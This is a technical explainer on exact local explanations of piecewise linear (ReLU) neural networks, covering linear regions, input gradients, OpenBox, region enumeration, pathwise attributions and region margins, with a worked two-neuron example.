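# Local explanation of piecewise linear neural networks by their constant gradients and by surrogate models

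## Background: networks made of linear pieces, and what a local explanation is

A piecewise linear network is a neural network whose output is a linear function of its input on each of many regions. Within a region, the network behaves exactly like an ordinary linear model, with a constant term and one coefficient per input feature, but the coefficients change from one region to the next. According to the primer *Piecewise Linear Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2022), such networks have existed since the 1970s and became a mainstream deep learning method after 2010.

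Linear pieces make a network's predictions easier to explain, because people already know how to read a linear model. Given an input, one can find the region that contains it and write down the coefficients that hold there, which describe the network exactly in that region.

### Predictors, hidden layers and input gradients

A predictor is a function that takes a list of numbers (the input features) describing a case and returns one or more numbers. For example, the input features might be the brightness values of an image's pixels, and the output might be a score for the class "bicycle".

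A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is an affine function of the neuron's inputs, which the literature usually calls linear. A neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the output) then passes this result through a fixed function, the activation. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

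The most familiar piecewise linear activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, s) for a sum s, so positive sums pass through unchanged and negative sums become zero. A ReLU neuron in the first hidden layer therefore has two modes, off and on. *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) describes the border between them as a hyperplane, which is a straight line when there are two input features. The neuron outputs zero on one side of the border, and its output rises with a constant slope on the other.

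The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one output with respect to each input feature. It differs from the gradient used in training, which is taken with respect to the weights. For a linear model, the input gradient is the list of coefficients, as *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) points out, and it is the same for every input. For a piecewise linear network, it is the same for every input within a given region.

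### Which architectures qualify

Affine functions are piecewise linear (they have a single piece), ReLU is piecewise linear, and a composition of piecewise linear functions is piecewise linear. From this, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) concludes that every feed-forward ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of its input. Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2023), in *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, add that sums of piecewise linear functions are also piecewise linear. One can therefore show that an architecture built by composition and addition is piecewise linear by checking that each of its parts is.

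Fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, are piecewise linear if their activation functions are. The same is true of convolutional networks, which slide one small set of weights across an image. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, note that convolution is a linear map whose weight matrix has a restricted form. A residual network adds a layer's input back to its output, and a sum of piecewise linear functions is piecewise linear. A recurrent network with ReLU neurons applies the same layer at every step of a sequence, so it is a long composition of piecewise linear functions with repeated weights. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, count all four among the piecewise linear networks.

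Other piecewise linear functions can replace ReLU. Leaky ReLU has a small slope for negative sums, where ReLU has a slope of zero. A maxout neuron computes several affine functions and returns the largest value, so it can have more than two linear pieces. Goujon and colleagues also list max pooling and average pooling, which summarise neighbouring values by their maximum or mean, and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values. Batch normalisation is piecewise linear only after training, when the averages it uses are constant.

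Curved activations such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are not piecewise linear, and neither is multiplying two activations together. This excludes the common gated recurrent networks and the attention layers of transformers, the architecture of present-day language models. Even a plain ReLU classifier usually ends in a softmax, a curved step that turns its class scores, called logits, into probabilities. Statements about exact linearity therefore apply only to the logits.

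### A network with two hidden neurons

The smallest useful example has two input features and one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons:

f(x1, x2) = 3·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) − 2·max(0, x1 − x2)

The hidden neurons are h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = max(0, x1 − x2), and the output layer computes 3h1 − 2h2. Neuron h1 is on above the line x1 + x2 = 1, and h2 is on below the line x1 = x2. The two lines cross at right angles at (0.5, 0.5) and cut the plane into four wedges. Within each wedge, the ReLUs can be removed from the formula by replacing each neuron with its sum if it is on or with zero if it is off.

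| Where | Neurons on | f(x1, x2) equals | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | h1 and h2 | x1 + 5·x2 − 3 | (1, 5) |
| x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 < x2 | h1 | 3·x1 + 3·x2 − 3 | (3, 3) |
| x1 + x2 < 1 and x1 > x2 | h2 | −2·x1 + 2·x2 | (−2, 2) |
| x1 + x2 < 1 and x1 < x2 | neither | 0 | (0, 0) |

The point (2, 1) lies in the wedge where both neurons are on. At this point h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so the output is 3·2 − 2·1 = 4. The formula in the table gives the same value, 2 + 5·1 − 3 = 4. Its coefficients 1 and 5 and its intercept −3 define the local linear model at this point.

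The activation pattern is the list of which piece of its activation each hidden neuron uses, here "h1 on, h2 on". A linear region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern. Lee and colleagues use the term this way and show that such a set is always a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Montúfar and colleagues instead define a linear region as the largest connected set on which the function is linear, which can merge several patterns if neighbouring ones produce the same coefficients. In the example the four gradients all differ, so both definitions give the same four wedges. The definition by pattern is more convenient for explaining a single prediction, since computing the output once is enough to find the pattern.

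The output is continuous where neighbouring pieces meet. On the line x1 = x2, the formulas x1 + 5·x2 − 3 and 3·x1 + 3·x2 − 3 both reduce to 6·x1 − 3, but the gradient jumps from (1, 5) to (3, 3) across the line.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A local explanation, in the sense used here, describes which small changes to a given input would change a given output, and by how much. At (2, 1), the gradient (1, 5) provides this information. Raising x2 from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 4 to 4.5, while raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 raises it only to 4.1. The gradient also gives the effect of combined changes. If x1 increases by 0.5 and x2 decreases by 0.1, the effects cancel (0.5·1 − 0.1·5 = 0), and the network's output at (2.5, 0.9) is still exactly 4.

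A change is "small" here if the changed input stays in the same region. At (2, 3), the local formula gives 14 but the network returns 12, because h2 switches off between the original input and (2, 3).

The gradient measures local sensitivity. People who ask for an explanation often want to know how much each feature contributed to the output, which can differ from sensitivity even in a linear model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a formula for the capital that two investments will produce in ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The output is far more sensitive to the second investment, but if someone puts 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second, the first supplies 10,500 of the final capital and the second supplies 1,000.

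Contribution also needs a reference point, because a feature contributes only in comparison with some other value it might have had. One simple method replaces a feature by zero and records how far the output falls. In the example network, f(0, 1) = 0 and f(2, 0) = −1, so this method gives x1 a contribution of 4 and x2 a contribution of 5. These are nearly equal, although the output is five times as sensitive to x2 as to x1. They also add up to 9, which exceeds the output of 4 by 5. The intercept of −3 accounts for 3 of this excess, and the other 2 arise because h2 switches off between (2, 1) and (0, 1). Another common method multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives contributions of 2 and 5 and assigns the intercept to neither feature. The gradient itself involves no such choice, because it has one correct value inside a linear region.

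Contributions also differ from sensitivities in that they can change in ranking within a region where the gradient is constant. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) take a function that equals 3·x1 + x2 where both features exceed 1, and x1 + 3·x2 where neither does. They apply integrated gradients, a contribution method that averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input, here (0, 0), and multiplies each feature's average by its change from the reference. The contributions of x1 and x2 are 10 and 6 at (4, 4), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking flips even though all three points lie in one region and have the same gradient, (3, 1). Srinivas and Fleuret call this result counter-intuitive, but it is so only for a reader who expected a sensitivity. The path from the reference input crosses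 another region, and a method that accounts for the whole output has to include the change in output there.

The term "global" has two meanings in this area, which can mislead readers. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) follows them, but elsewhere "global" usually describes an explanation of the whole model. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes sensitivities from contributions more plainly, stating that sensitivity analysis explains a variation in the function's value but not the value itself.

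### Weights, queries and surrogates

How someone can explain a network depends on whether they can see its weights. If they can, they can compute the input gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all the features. Many deployed models are black boxes that only accept inputs and return outputs, so anyone explaining them has to learn their behaviour from queries. Anyone could get the values 4, 4.1 and 4.5 given above by querying the example network.

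An alternative is to fit a surrogate, a simpler or more convenient model that imitates the predictor near one input or over a wider area, and interpret that instead. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, fits a linear model to the predictor's outputs around one input. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the predictor's outputs or gradients over a stated set of inputs. A surrogate can match outputs well and gradients badly, so it matters which was checked.

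### Where the ideas came from

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) introduced gradients to the literature on explanation in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. Sensitivity analysis was already common in other fields, but the usual machine learning tools ranked features for a whole dataset at once. Baehrens and colleagues proposed explaining each prediction separately, by the gradient of the predicted class probability at that input. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strongly.

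The main test by Baehrens and colleagues used a probabilistic classifier that predicted from counts of 142 molecular substructures whether a chemical compound causes mutations. They computed gradients for 4,512 test compounds. Nine of ten known mutagenic substructures had positive gradients, and all five known detoxifying substructures had negative ones. Epoxides, one of the mutagenic groups, raised the predicted risk in most compounds, but their gradient was slightly negative in nearly all the steroids that contained them, which matches an immunity that chemists had reported in 1983. This exception supports *local* explanation, because a single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden it. The test checked both whether the model had learned the chemistry and whether the gradient reveals what the model learned, so a mismatch would have been hard to interpret. The one mutagenic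 substructure without positive gradients was rare in the data, and they attributed the result to the training set.

The same paper contains an early surrogate for classifiers that return only a label, which has no useful gradient. Baehrens and colleagues fitted a second classifier to the labels, one that estimates a smooth class probability from nearby examples, and took the gradient of that probability. On handwritten twos and eights, the surrogate disagreed with the original classifier on 2% of the test images. The surrogate's gradient describes where the labels change but carries no information about the slope of the original score, so two classifiers that assign the same labels everywhere receive identical explanations even if their underlying scores differ.

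Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient to deep image classifiers. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance to the score. A deep network's score is not linear in the pixels, so they approximated it near the given image by its first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function tangent to it there. They displayed the size of each pixel's derivative as a picture, called a saliency map. They tested the maps by using them to locate objects in a public competition, and reached an error of 46.4% with a network trained only on image labels, against 29.9% for the winning entry. This result is evidence that the pixels with large derivatives tend to lie on or near the object, but it is weaker evidence about whether those pixels account for the score.

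Also in December 2013, Pascanu and colleagues published a study of why deep networks outperform shallow ones. They counted linear regions to measure how complicated a function a network can represent. Montúfar and colleagues sharpened the counts the next year and extended the analysis to maxout. In an appendix, they also trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers on photographs of faces. For a given face, they tracked which linear piece was in use at each layer and multiplied out the corresponding weights to get the exact linear map from the pixels to the neuron they were studying. The map has one coefficient per pixel, so they could show it as an image.

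Montúfar and colleagues regarded these pictures as a by-product of the theory, but the coefficients in them are the same derivatives that Simonyan and colleagues had computed as an approximation. When every layer is piecewise linear, the Taylor expansion is exact throughout the region, and Montúfar and colleagues' product of weights gives the coefficients for a network of any depth.

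## Computing the exact local linear model from the weights

Montúfar and colleagues obtained the coefficients for their face images by multiplying weight matrices. The same calculation works for any piecewise linear network whose weights are available, and a little more algebra gives the intercept and the inequalities that define the linear region.

### Collapsing the layers into one matrix

A network with two hidden layers has a weight matrix W1 and bias vector b1 in its first hidden layer, W2 and b2 in its second, and W3 and b3 in its output layer. For an input x, the sums in the first hidden layer are W1·x + b1.

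The network would be one affine function if not for its activations. But for a given input, each neuron uses only one linear piece of its activation, and that piece has a slope and an intercept. For ReLU, the slope is 1 or 0 and the intercept is always 0. Other activations can have nonzero intercepts. For example, the top piece of max(0, min(1, s)) has slope 0 and intercept 1. A maxout neuron can be replaced by whichever of its affine functions is largest at that input.

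For a ReLU network, the slopes of the first hidden layer go into a matrix D1, which has a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on and zeros everywhere else. D2 holds the slopes of the second layer. The first layer's output becomes D1·(W1·x + b1), which no longer contains a maximum. Substituting this into the second layer, and the result into the output layer, gives A·x + c, where

A = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1

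c = W3·D2·W2·D1·b1 + W3·D2·b2 + b3

Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, write out these two formulas and extend them to any depth by induction. If the layers so far compute an affine function of the input, adding another affine layer with fixed slopes keeps it affine. Each row of A holds the coefficients of one output, and c holds the intercepts. If the pieces of the activation have their own intercepts, these pass through the later layers as the biases do and are included in c.

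The example network has one hidden layer, whose weight matrix W1 has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The hidden biases are −1 and 0, and the output weights are 3 and −2. At (2, 1) both neurons are on, so the coefficients are 3·(1, 1) − 2·(1, −1) = (1, 5) and the intercept is 3·(−1) − 2·0 = −3. At (2, 3) the pre-activation of h2 is −1, so its diagonal entry is 0, which removes the second term and leaves the coefficients (3, 3).

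For the local linear model of a single output, backpropagation is quicker than the matrix product. It gives the coefficients, and the intercept is the output minus the dot product of the coefficients and the input, here 4 − (1·2 + 5·1) = −3. The matrix product is still useful because it also gives the coefficients of every hidden neuron's sum, which define the region where the model holds.

### The inequalities behind a region

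*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves that the inputs sharing an activation pattern form a convex polyhedron. The proof works through the network from the first layer to the last.

Each neuron in the first hidden layer applies its activation to a weighted sum that is an affine function of the input x. The neuron uses a particular piece of its activation when this sum lies in a particular interval, and each finite end of the interval gives one linear inequality in x. Once these pieces are fixed, the first layer's outputs are affine in x, and so are the sums in the second layer. The conditions on those sums are therefore also linear inequalities in x, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. A network with N hidden neurons needs at most 2N inequalities to define a region. With ReLU it needs only N, because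 each interval has one finite end, at zero.

Each inequality holds on one side of a flat boundary. If two inputs satisfy all of the inequalities, so does every point on the straight line between them, so the region is convex. Just two inequalities, x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2, define the region that contains (2, 1).

In deeper networks, a later neuron's border is straight within each region of the earlier layers but can bend where it crosses between regions. Suppose a further neuron, max(0, f(x1, x2) − 1), followed the example network. Where h1 and h2 are both on, the new neuron switches on at the line x1 + 5·x2 = 4. Where only h1 is on, it switches on at 3·x1 + 3·x2 = 4. These lines meet at (2/3, 2/3) on the border of h2, so the new neuron's border has a corner there. Each region still has straight sides, because it lies entirely on one side of the border of h2.

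Some inequalities are redundant because others already imply them. If the example network had a third hidden neuron, max(0, x1 + x2), the region around (2, 1) would gain the inequality x1 + x2 > 0, which already follows from x1 + x2 > 1. A linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, can detect this by finding the smallest value of x1 + x2 that the other inequalities allow. If that value exceeds 0, the new inequality is redundant.

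### On the boundary

The gradient usually does not exist at the boundary between two regions, because it jumps there. In *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2025) treat each region as including its boundary and prove that the region's formula equals the network's output everywhere in the region. Neighbouring regions therefore share their boundary, and both formulas give the network's output there.

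At (1, 1) the sum of h2 is zero, and the formulas on both sides give an output of 3. Raising x1 to 1.1 moves the input into the region with gradient (1, 5) and adds 0.1 to the output. Lowering x1 to 0.9 moves it into the region with gradient (3, 3) and subtracts 0.3. No single coefficient for x1 describes both changes, so a complete explanation at this point needs both gradients. Chu et al. and Barua et al. count a ReLU neuron whose sum is zero as off, so their methods would give only (3, 3) here, which is wrong for an increase in x1.

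Boundaries have no volume, so inputs with continuous features almost never lie exactly on one. Inputs made of whole numbers, such as counts, can lie on one more easily.

### Why probabilities have no constant gradient

Chu and colleagues describe the whole classifier as piecewise linear, including the softmax at the end, although only the logits are. For logits z1, z2 and so on, the probability of class i is

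p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …)

If g_i is the gradient of logit i, the gradient of probability p_i is p_i·(g_i − p_1·g_1 − p_2·g_2 − …). Inside a linear region, the logit gradients are constant, but the probabilities change with the input, so the gradient of p_i changes too.

Suppose the example network outputs the logit of a two-class classifier, and a sigmoid turns it into a probability p. The gradient of p is p·(1 − p) times (1, 5). At (2, 1) the logit is 4, p is about 0.98, and the gradient is about (0.018, 0.088). At (2, 0.2), which lies in the same region, the logit is 0, p is 0.5, and the gradient is (0.25, 1.25), about fourteen times as large. Within a region, only the gradient's length varies when there are two classes, but its direction can also vary when there are three or more, because the weighting of the g's shifts.

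Softmax keeps the classes in order. Dethise and Canini point out in *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks* that the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, so the logits alone determine the predicted class. Inside a region, the border between two classes is the flat surface where their logits are equal.

Adding the same amount to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged, so a pixel with a large coefficient in both rows of a two-class model may have no effect on the prediction. An explanation of why a network preferred one class to another should therefore use the difference between their rows of coefficients. Dethise and Canini offer this difference as a separate kind of explanation, in which the largest weight belongs to the feature that would most widen the gap between the two highest-scoring classes.

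### OpenBox

Chu and colleagues turned the derivation into an algorithm called OpenBox. It takes a trained network and its training inputs, and handles each input as follows:

1. Run the input through the network and record its activation pattern.
2. If the pattern is already on the list, go to the next input.
3. Otherwise, multiply out the matrices for this pattern and store the resulting linear classifier with the inequalities of its region.

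The result is a list of linear classifiers, each with the region where it applies. If a later input has a new pattern, OpenBox adds an entry. A ReLU network with N hidden neurons could have as many as 2^N patterns, but OpenBox does not list them all. Barua and colleagues describe it as a computationally intensive method that analyses every region, but the published algorithm analyses only the regions containing the inputs it is given.

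The amount of computation depends on the layer sizes. The image networks that Chu and colleagues tested have 784 inputs, hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons, and 2 outputs. By their formulas, finding a pattern takes 6,288 multiplications and working out a new region takes 15,700. Even if each of the 8,000 training images had its own region, the total would be about 176 million multiplications, a small job for any computer. Wide layers need far more, because the number of multiplications per region includes the product of neighbouring layer sizes and the number of inputs. Two adjacent hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each would need about 785 million multiplications per region on images of the same size.

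An OpenBox explanation consists of decision features and boundary features. The decision features are the coefficients of the region's linear classifier, with one row per class. The boundary features are the coefficients of the inequalities that define the region, and they explain why the input is in that region. For the example network at (2, 1), the decision features are (1, 5), and the boundary features are (1, 1) for h1 and (1, −1) for h2.

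### How OpenBox compared with LIME

Chu and colleagues first trained a network with 22 hidden neurons on 20,000 points in the plane. When they coloured the points by activation pattern, each colour filled a convex polygon, consistent with the proof. They then trained two networks with 10 hidden neurons each on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One was trained to tell ankle boots from bags, and the other to tell coats from pullovers.

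For each task they compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test images, because LIME could not process the full test set in 24 hours. OpenBox's predicted probabilities were identical to the network's on every image. LIME's differed somewhat for boots and bags and badly for coats and pullovers, and some fell below 0 or above 1. OpenBox's match follows from the algebra, so it tests the implementation more than the method. LIME's task was also harder, since it had to estimate from queries what OpenBox could compute from the weights.

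They next tested whether similar images receive similar explanations. For each image, they found its nearest neighbour and computed the cosine similarity between the two lists of decision features, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. OpenBox scored exactly 1 for the roughly half of images whose nearest neighbour was in the same region. LIME's similarities were much lower. These figures partly reflect how small the networks were, since OpenBox found only 78 and 23 patterns in them. High similarity is also desirable only where the network behaves similarly on both images. If the gradient changes between two neighbours, an exact method must give different explanations.

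### Networks trained to be easier to read

An exact explanation can still be hard to understand. Chu and colleagues displayed the decision features as images, using the region that held the most training examples. The bright areas fell on recognisable parts of boots and bags, such as the heel and ankle of a boot, but the pattern for coats and pullovers was cluttered.

They therefore trained a second version of each network with constraints that keep the weights non-negative and push many of them to zero. In such a network, brightening a pixel cannot lower a logit, so each class's coefficients show only the pixels that raise its score. The decision features became much cleaner, with the collar and chest standing out for coats and the shoulders for pullovers. The networks lost almost no accuracy, while logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, lost a lot under the same constraints.

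| Model | Test accuracy, boots and bags | Test accuracy, coats and pullovers |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 99.9% | 86.8% |
| Network, constrained | 99.9% | 86.7% |
| Logistic regression | 99.7% | 83.9% |
| Logistic regression, constrained | 77.6% | 69.8% |
| Logistic regression, constrained, labels swapped | 98.9% | 79.1% |

The boundary features of the constrained networks also looked like parts of garments. For boots and bags, the largest region contained nearly all the training images of both kinds. It had two boundaries that mattered, one with features resembling a boot and the other with features resembling a bag.

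In the coat and pullover network, one region held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its linear classifier was right on 89.4% of them. Unconstrained logistic regression was right on only 84.7% of all 8,000. Most of the advantage must come from the region's classifier itself, since leaving out 126 images can account for only a point or two. Even if the classifier got all 126 wrong, it would still be right on about 88% of the full set. These results do not support Chu and colleagues' interpretation that the network uses a "divide and conquer" strategy, setting aside a few awkward images so that a linear classifier can separate the rest. Constrained logistic regression probably did so badly because a single row of non-negative weights can only count pixels in favour of one class. The network has a row for each class, and the difference between them can have either sign.

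### Altering images and diagnosing errors

If the decision features identify the pixels that matter, changing those pixels should change the prediction. Chu and colleagues set the pixels with the largest weights to zero in the 600 sampled images of each task, and recorded how much the constrained network's probability changed and how many images changed class. For any given number of altered pixels, the pixels OpenBox chose had a larger effect on both measures than the pixels LIME chose. The gap was wider for boots and bags, where nearly all the network's probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Probabilities in that range hardly respond to small changes in the input, so LIME had little variation to fit, whereas OpenBox uses the logits, which do not flatten out.

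Setting a pixel to zero can be a large change, and it may move the image into another region where the coefficients no longer apply. The test therefore shows that, in these networks, the ranking of pixels remained useful over larger changes to the image, which does not follow from the algebra.

Chu and colleagues also looked at four images that the networks had misclassified with high confidence. One was a coat with a scattered mosaic pattern, which overlapped more with the decision features for pullovers than with those for coats. Another was a pullover with a white collar and chest and dark shoulders, which matched the features for coats. These explanations are plausible, but they did not test them, for instance by editing the mosaic out of the picture or retraining the network.

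### One input at a time

Barua and colleagues apply the formulas for A and c to each input separately in their toolkit, Re3. They tested it on five tabular datasets with 4 to 57 features, using networks with one hidden layer of 8 neurons, two of 8 and 4, or three of 16, 8 and 4. They also tested it on a convolutional network for images of digits and clothing. Re3 reproduced the networks' predictions without error. It also lets a developer change a feature and compute the new output directly from A and c. This output is exact only if the changed input stays in the same region, so Re3 also measures the distance to the nearest boundary.

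### Every region within a range of inputs

OpenBox covers only the regions that contain data, so it can miss unusual behaviour between the training points. Dethise and Canini avoid this by finding every linear region within a range the user specifies. They give each ReLU neuron a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and write the network as a set of linear constraints on these variables and the inputs. A standard solver then searches for an input in the range that satisfies the constraints. Each time it finds one, the method records the activation pattern, excludes it and searches again, until none are left.

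This search would end after two patterns on the example network with x1 between 1 and 3 and x2 between 0.5 and 1.5. Neuron h1 is on throughout this rectangle, while h2 is off only in a small triangle in one corner. The explanation for the rectangle would be 3·x1 + 3·x2 − 3 in the triangle and x1 + 5·x2 − 3 elsewhere.

The largest network in their case studies was Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video. It has 25 inputs, a convolutional layer of 768 neurons, a fully connected layer of 128 and 6 outputs, one for each bitrate. Dethise and Canini held 23 of the inputs at their average values and mapped the decision over the other two, the amount of buffered video and the network speed. The chosen bitrate rose with both, as it should, but it went straight from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second, and the network never chose the 1,200 setting anywhere on the map. A complete search is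 needed to establish such a gap, which sampling a few points could only suggest. The network may still choose 1,200 for other values of the 23 fixed inputs.

Another case study compared a network with the function it was trained to approximate. The network had five inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the target function used different inputs in different quadrants. The exact coefficients mostly ranked the relevant inputs first, but in several regions an irrelevant input had a larger coefficient than a relevant one. Because an exact explanation reproduces the network's mistakes, it is useful for finding them.

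Dethise and Canini also compared their method with LIME and SHAP, another widely used method that estimates contributions by sampling. They explained one input 200 times with each method. The exact coefficients never changed, while the sampled ones varied from run to run. They measured this variation from each method's own average, so the test shows how repeatable the methods are but not how close LIME and SHAP come to the true coefficients.

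To compare features with different units, they multiply each coefficient by the range of its feature. If x1 ran from 0 to 10 and x2 from 0 to 1, the example's coefficients of 1 and 5 would become 10 and 5, and x1 would rank first. But each scaled coefficient gives the effect of a change across the feature's whole range, and the local model may not hold that far.

Each of Dethise and Canini's examples took between a few seconds and a few minutes to solve. The solving time has no upper limit, and network size was a poor guide to it. They say the method does not suit image or language models.

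Preto and Finger also extract every region, by trying both settings of each neuron layer by layer. They use a linear program to find combinations whose inequalities contradict one another, and drop these before extending them through later layers. Without this pruning, the number of combinations would double with each added hidden neuron.

### Splitting the coefficients by path

For large networks, finding the coefficients at a single input still takes little computation, but they combine the effects of a very large number of neurons. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) splits these coefficients, which are the input gradient, into parts. It builds on "unwrapping" (Sudjianto and colleagues, 2020), which describes a ReLU network as one linear model per activation pattern.

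A path runs from the input to the output through one neuron in each hidden layer. Multiplying the weights along a path gives its share of the coefficients, and a path with any neuron off contributes nothing. The example network has two paths. The one through h1 contributes 3·(1, 1) = (3, 3) and the one through h2 contributes −2·(1, −1) = (−2, 2), which add up to (1, 5). The coefficient of x1 is small because the contributions of 3 and −2 partly cancel, which the total alone does not show.

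Lim and colleagues keep only the neurons that most favour a chosen class and build the explanation from the paths through them. They tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier, retrained to sort photographs into ten classes. For a picture of a fox, one set of paths highlighted the eyes and another highlighted an ear. When the network labelled a picture of a mantis as a prison, the paths for "prison" highlighted a background that looked like bars.

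They also measured how the classifier responded as they added or removed an image's pixels in order of importance. A good ranking should score high on insertion and low on deletion. The pathwise method scored 0.936 on insertion and 0.179 on deletion, compared with 0.822 and 0.255 for the plain gradient, and 0.883 and 0.215 for the gradient multiplied by the input. The gradient multiplied by the input is the fairer comparison, because the pathwise maps are also multiplied by the input. Two competing methods did slightly better on deletion.

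An explanation that leaves out paths is no longer exact. For example, keeping only h1 at (2, 1) gives the explanation (3, 3), which implies that raising x1 by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output. It actually adds 0.1. Pathwise explanations can separate the different pieces of evidence behind a prediction, but they no longer measure the network's local sensitivity.

### Rules from the inequalities

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, explain why a network chose a class using the inequalities that define the input's region. They add the condition that the chosen class has the highest score, then use linear programs to remove any redundant constraints.

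Suppose a positive output of the example network means class A and a negative output means class B. At (2, 1) the starting conditions are x1 + x2 > 1, x1 > x2 and x1 + 5·x2 > 3. The first follows from the other two, so the rule shortens to "x1 > x2 and x1 + 5·x2 > 3". Every input that satisfies the rule belongs to class A, but some inputs in class A do not satisfy it, such as (2, 3), which lies in a different region.

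To explain why the network did not choose some other class, Woods and colleagues first check whether any input in the same region would receive that class. For (2, 1) and class B, (2, 0) is such an input, so the answer is that x1 + 5·x2 − 3 is positive at (2, 1). If the region contains no such input, they switch one neuron of the activation pattern, then two, and so on until they reach a region that does. The answer is then the list of inequalities that differ between the two regions.

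This second kind of answer can mislead. At (2, 3) only h1 is on, and no input in the region belongs to class B. Switching on h2 leads to a region that contains class B inputs, so the method would give x1 < x2 as the reason the input is not in class B. But raising x1 from 2 to 3.1 reverses that inequality, and the output is 15.1, still firmly in class A. The inequality keeps the input out of a region where class B is possible, but violating it does not by itself change the class.

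Woods and colleagues report no tests of their method on networks of any size. A "why" answer needs one linear program per inequality, so the number of programs grows in proportion to the number of neurons. A "why not" answer requires a search through all 2^N patterns in the worst case, although they expect the search to end early in practice. They also concede that the rules may not satisfy users, since each neuron can add an inequality and each inequality can involve every input feature. One remedy they propose is to train networks with many zero weights, as Chu and colleagues did for images of clothing.

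## How large the linear regions are and how stable the explanation is

An exact local linear model is of limited use if a tiny change moves the input out of its region. The inequalities that define the region determine the region margin, which is the distance from the input to the nearest boundary.

### The region margin

Each hidden neuron has a pre-activation z, the sum that enters its activation, and this sum has its own input gradient g. Inside the region, z is an affine function of the input. A step of length d changes z by at most d·‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of g (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The change is that large only if the step runs directly along g or against it. A ReLU neuron switches when z reaches zero, so the shortest step that switches it has length |z| / ‖g‖. The nearest boundary belongs to the neuron with the smallest such distance:

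region margin = minimum over hidden neurons of |z| / ‖g‖

At (2, 1) in the example network, h1 has z = 2 and g = (1, 1), so its border is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 away. Neuron h2 has z = 1 and g = (1, −1), so its border is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 away. The region margin is the smaller distance, 0.71, and the nearest boundary point is (1.5, 1.5).

The formula also works for deep networks, even though the borders of later neurons bend. It treats each border as an infinite flat surface, and part of that surface may lie outside the region, where the neuron's real border runs elsewhere. But a straight path from the input to such a part crosses another neuron's border first, so that border is closer. Lee and colleagues prove that the minimum is always the distance to a real boundary of the region.

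A neuron with a large gradient can bring the region's boundary close even if its pre-activation is large. Suppose again that another neuron, max(0, f(x1, x2) − 1), follows the example network. At (2, 1) its pre-activation is 3, larger than those of h1 and h2. Its gradient is (1, 5), with length √26, so its border is 3/√26 ≈ 0.59 away, which reduces the margin from 0.71 to that distance.

Lee and colleagues also calculate how far one feature can move while the others stay fixed. At (2, 1) in the original network, x1 can fall by 1 or rise without limit, and x2 can fall by 2 or rise by 1. These ranges are often more practical than the margin because they show where a coefficient applies. With x1 fixed at 2, the coefficient of 5 applies for x2 between −1 and 2. If all the features can change at once by up to the same amount, the divisor is the sum of the absolute derivatives instead of ‖g‖. At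 (2, 1), each feature can then change by only 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. In an image with thousands of pixels, the sum of the absolute derivatives can be far larger than ‖g‖, so tiny coordinated changes to all the pixels can switch a neuron on or off.

### Why the gradient may hold further

The margin is only a lower bound on how far the input can move before the gradient changes. It measures the distance in the worst direction, and the input may be able to move much farther in other directions. For example, it can move from (2, 1) to (100, 1) without changing the gradient.

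Crossing a boundary may also leave the gradient unchanged. Suppose the extra neuron max(0, f(x1, x2) − 1) is the network's only output. At (0, 0.2) this neuron is off, so the output is 0 and the gradient is (0, 0). The border of h2 is only 0.14 away, but switching h2 on there leaves the output neuron off. The gradient first changes where f rises above 1, at a distance of 0.80. Such cases are exceptions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that in a typical network the gradient differs between most regions.

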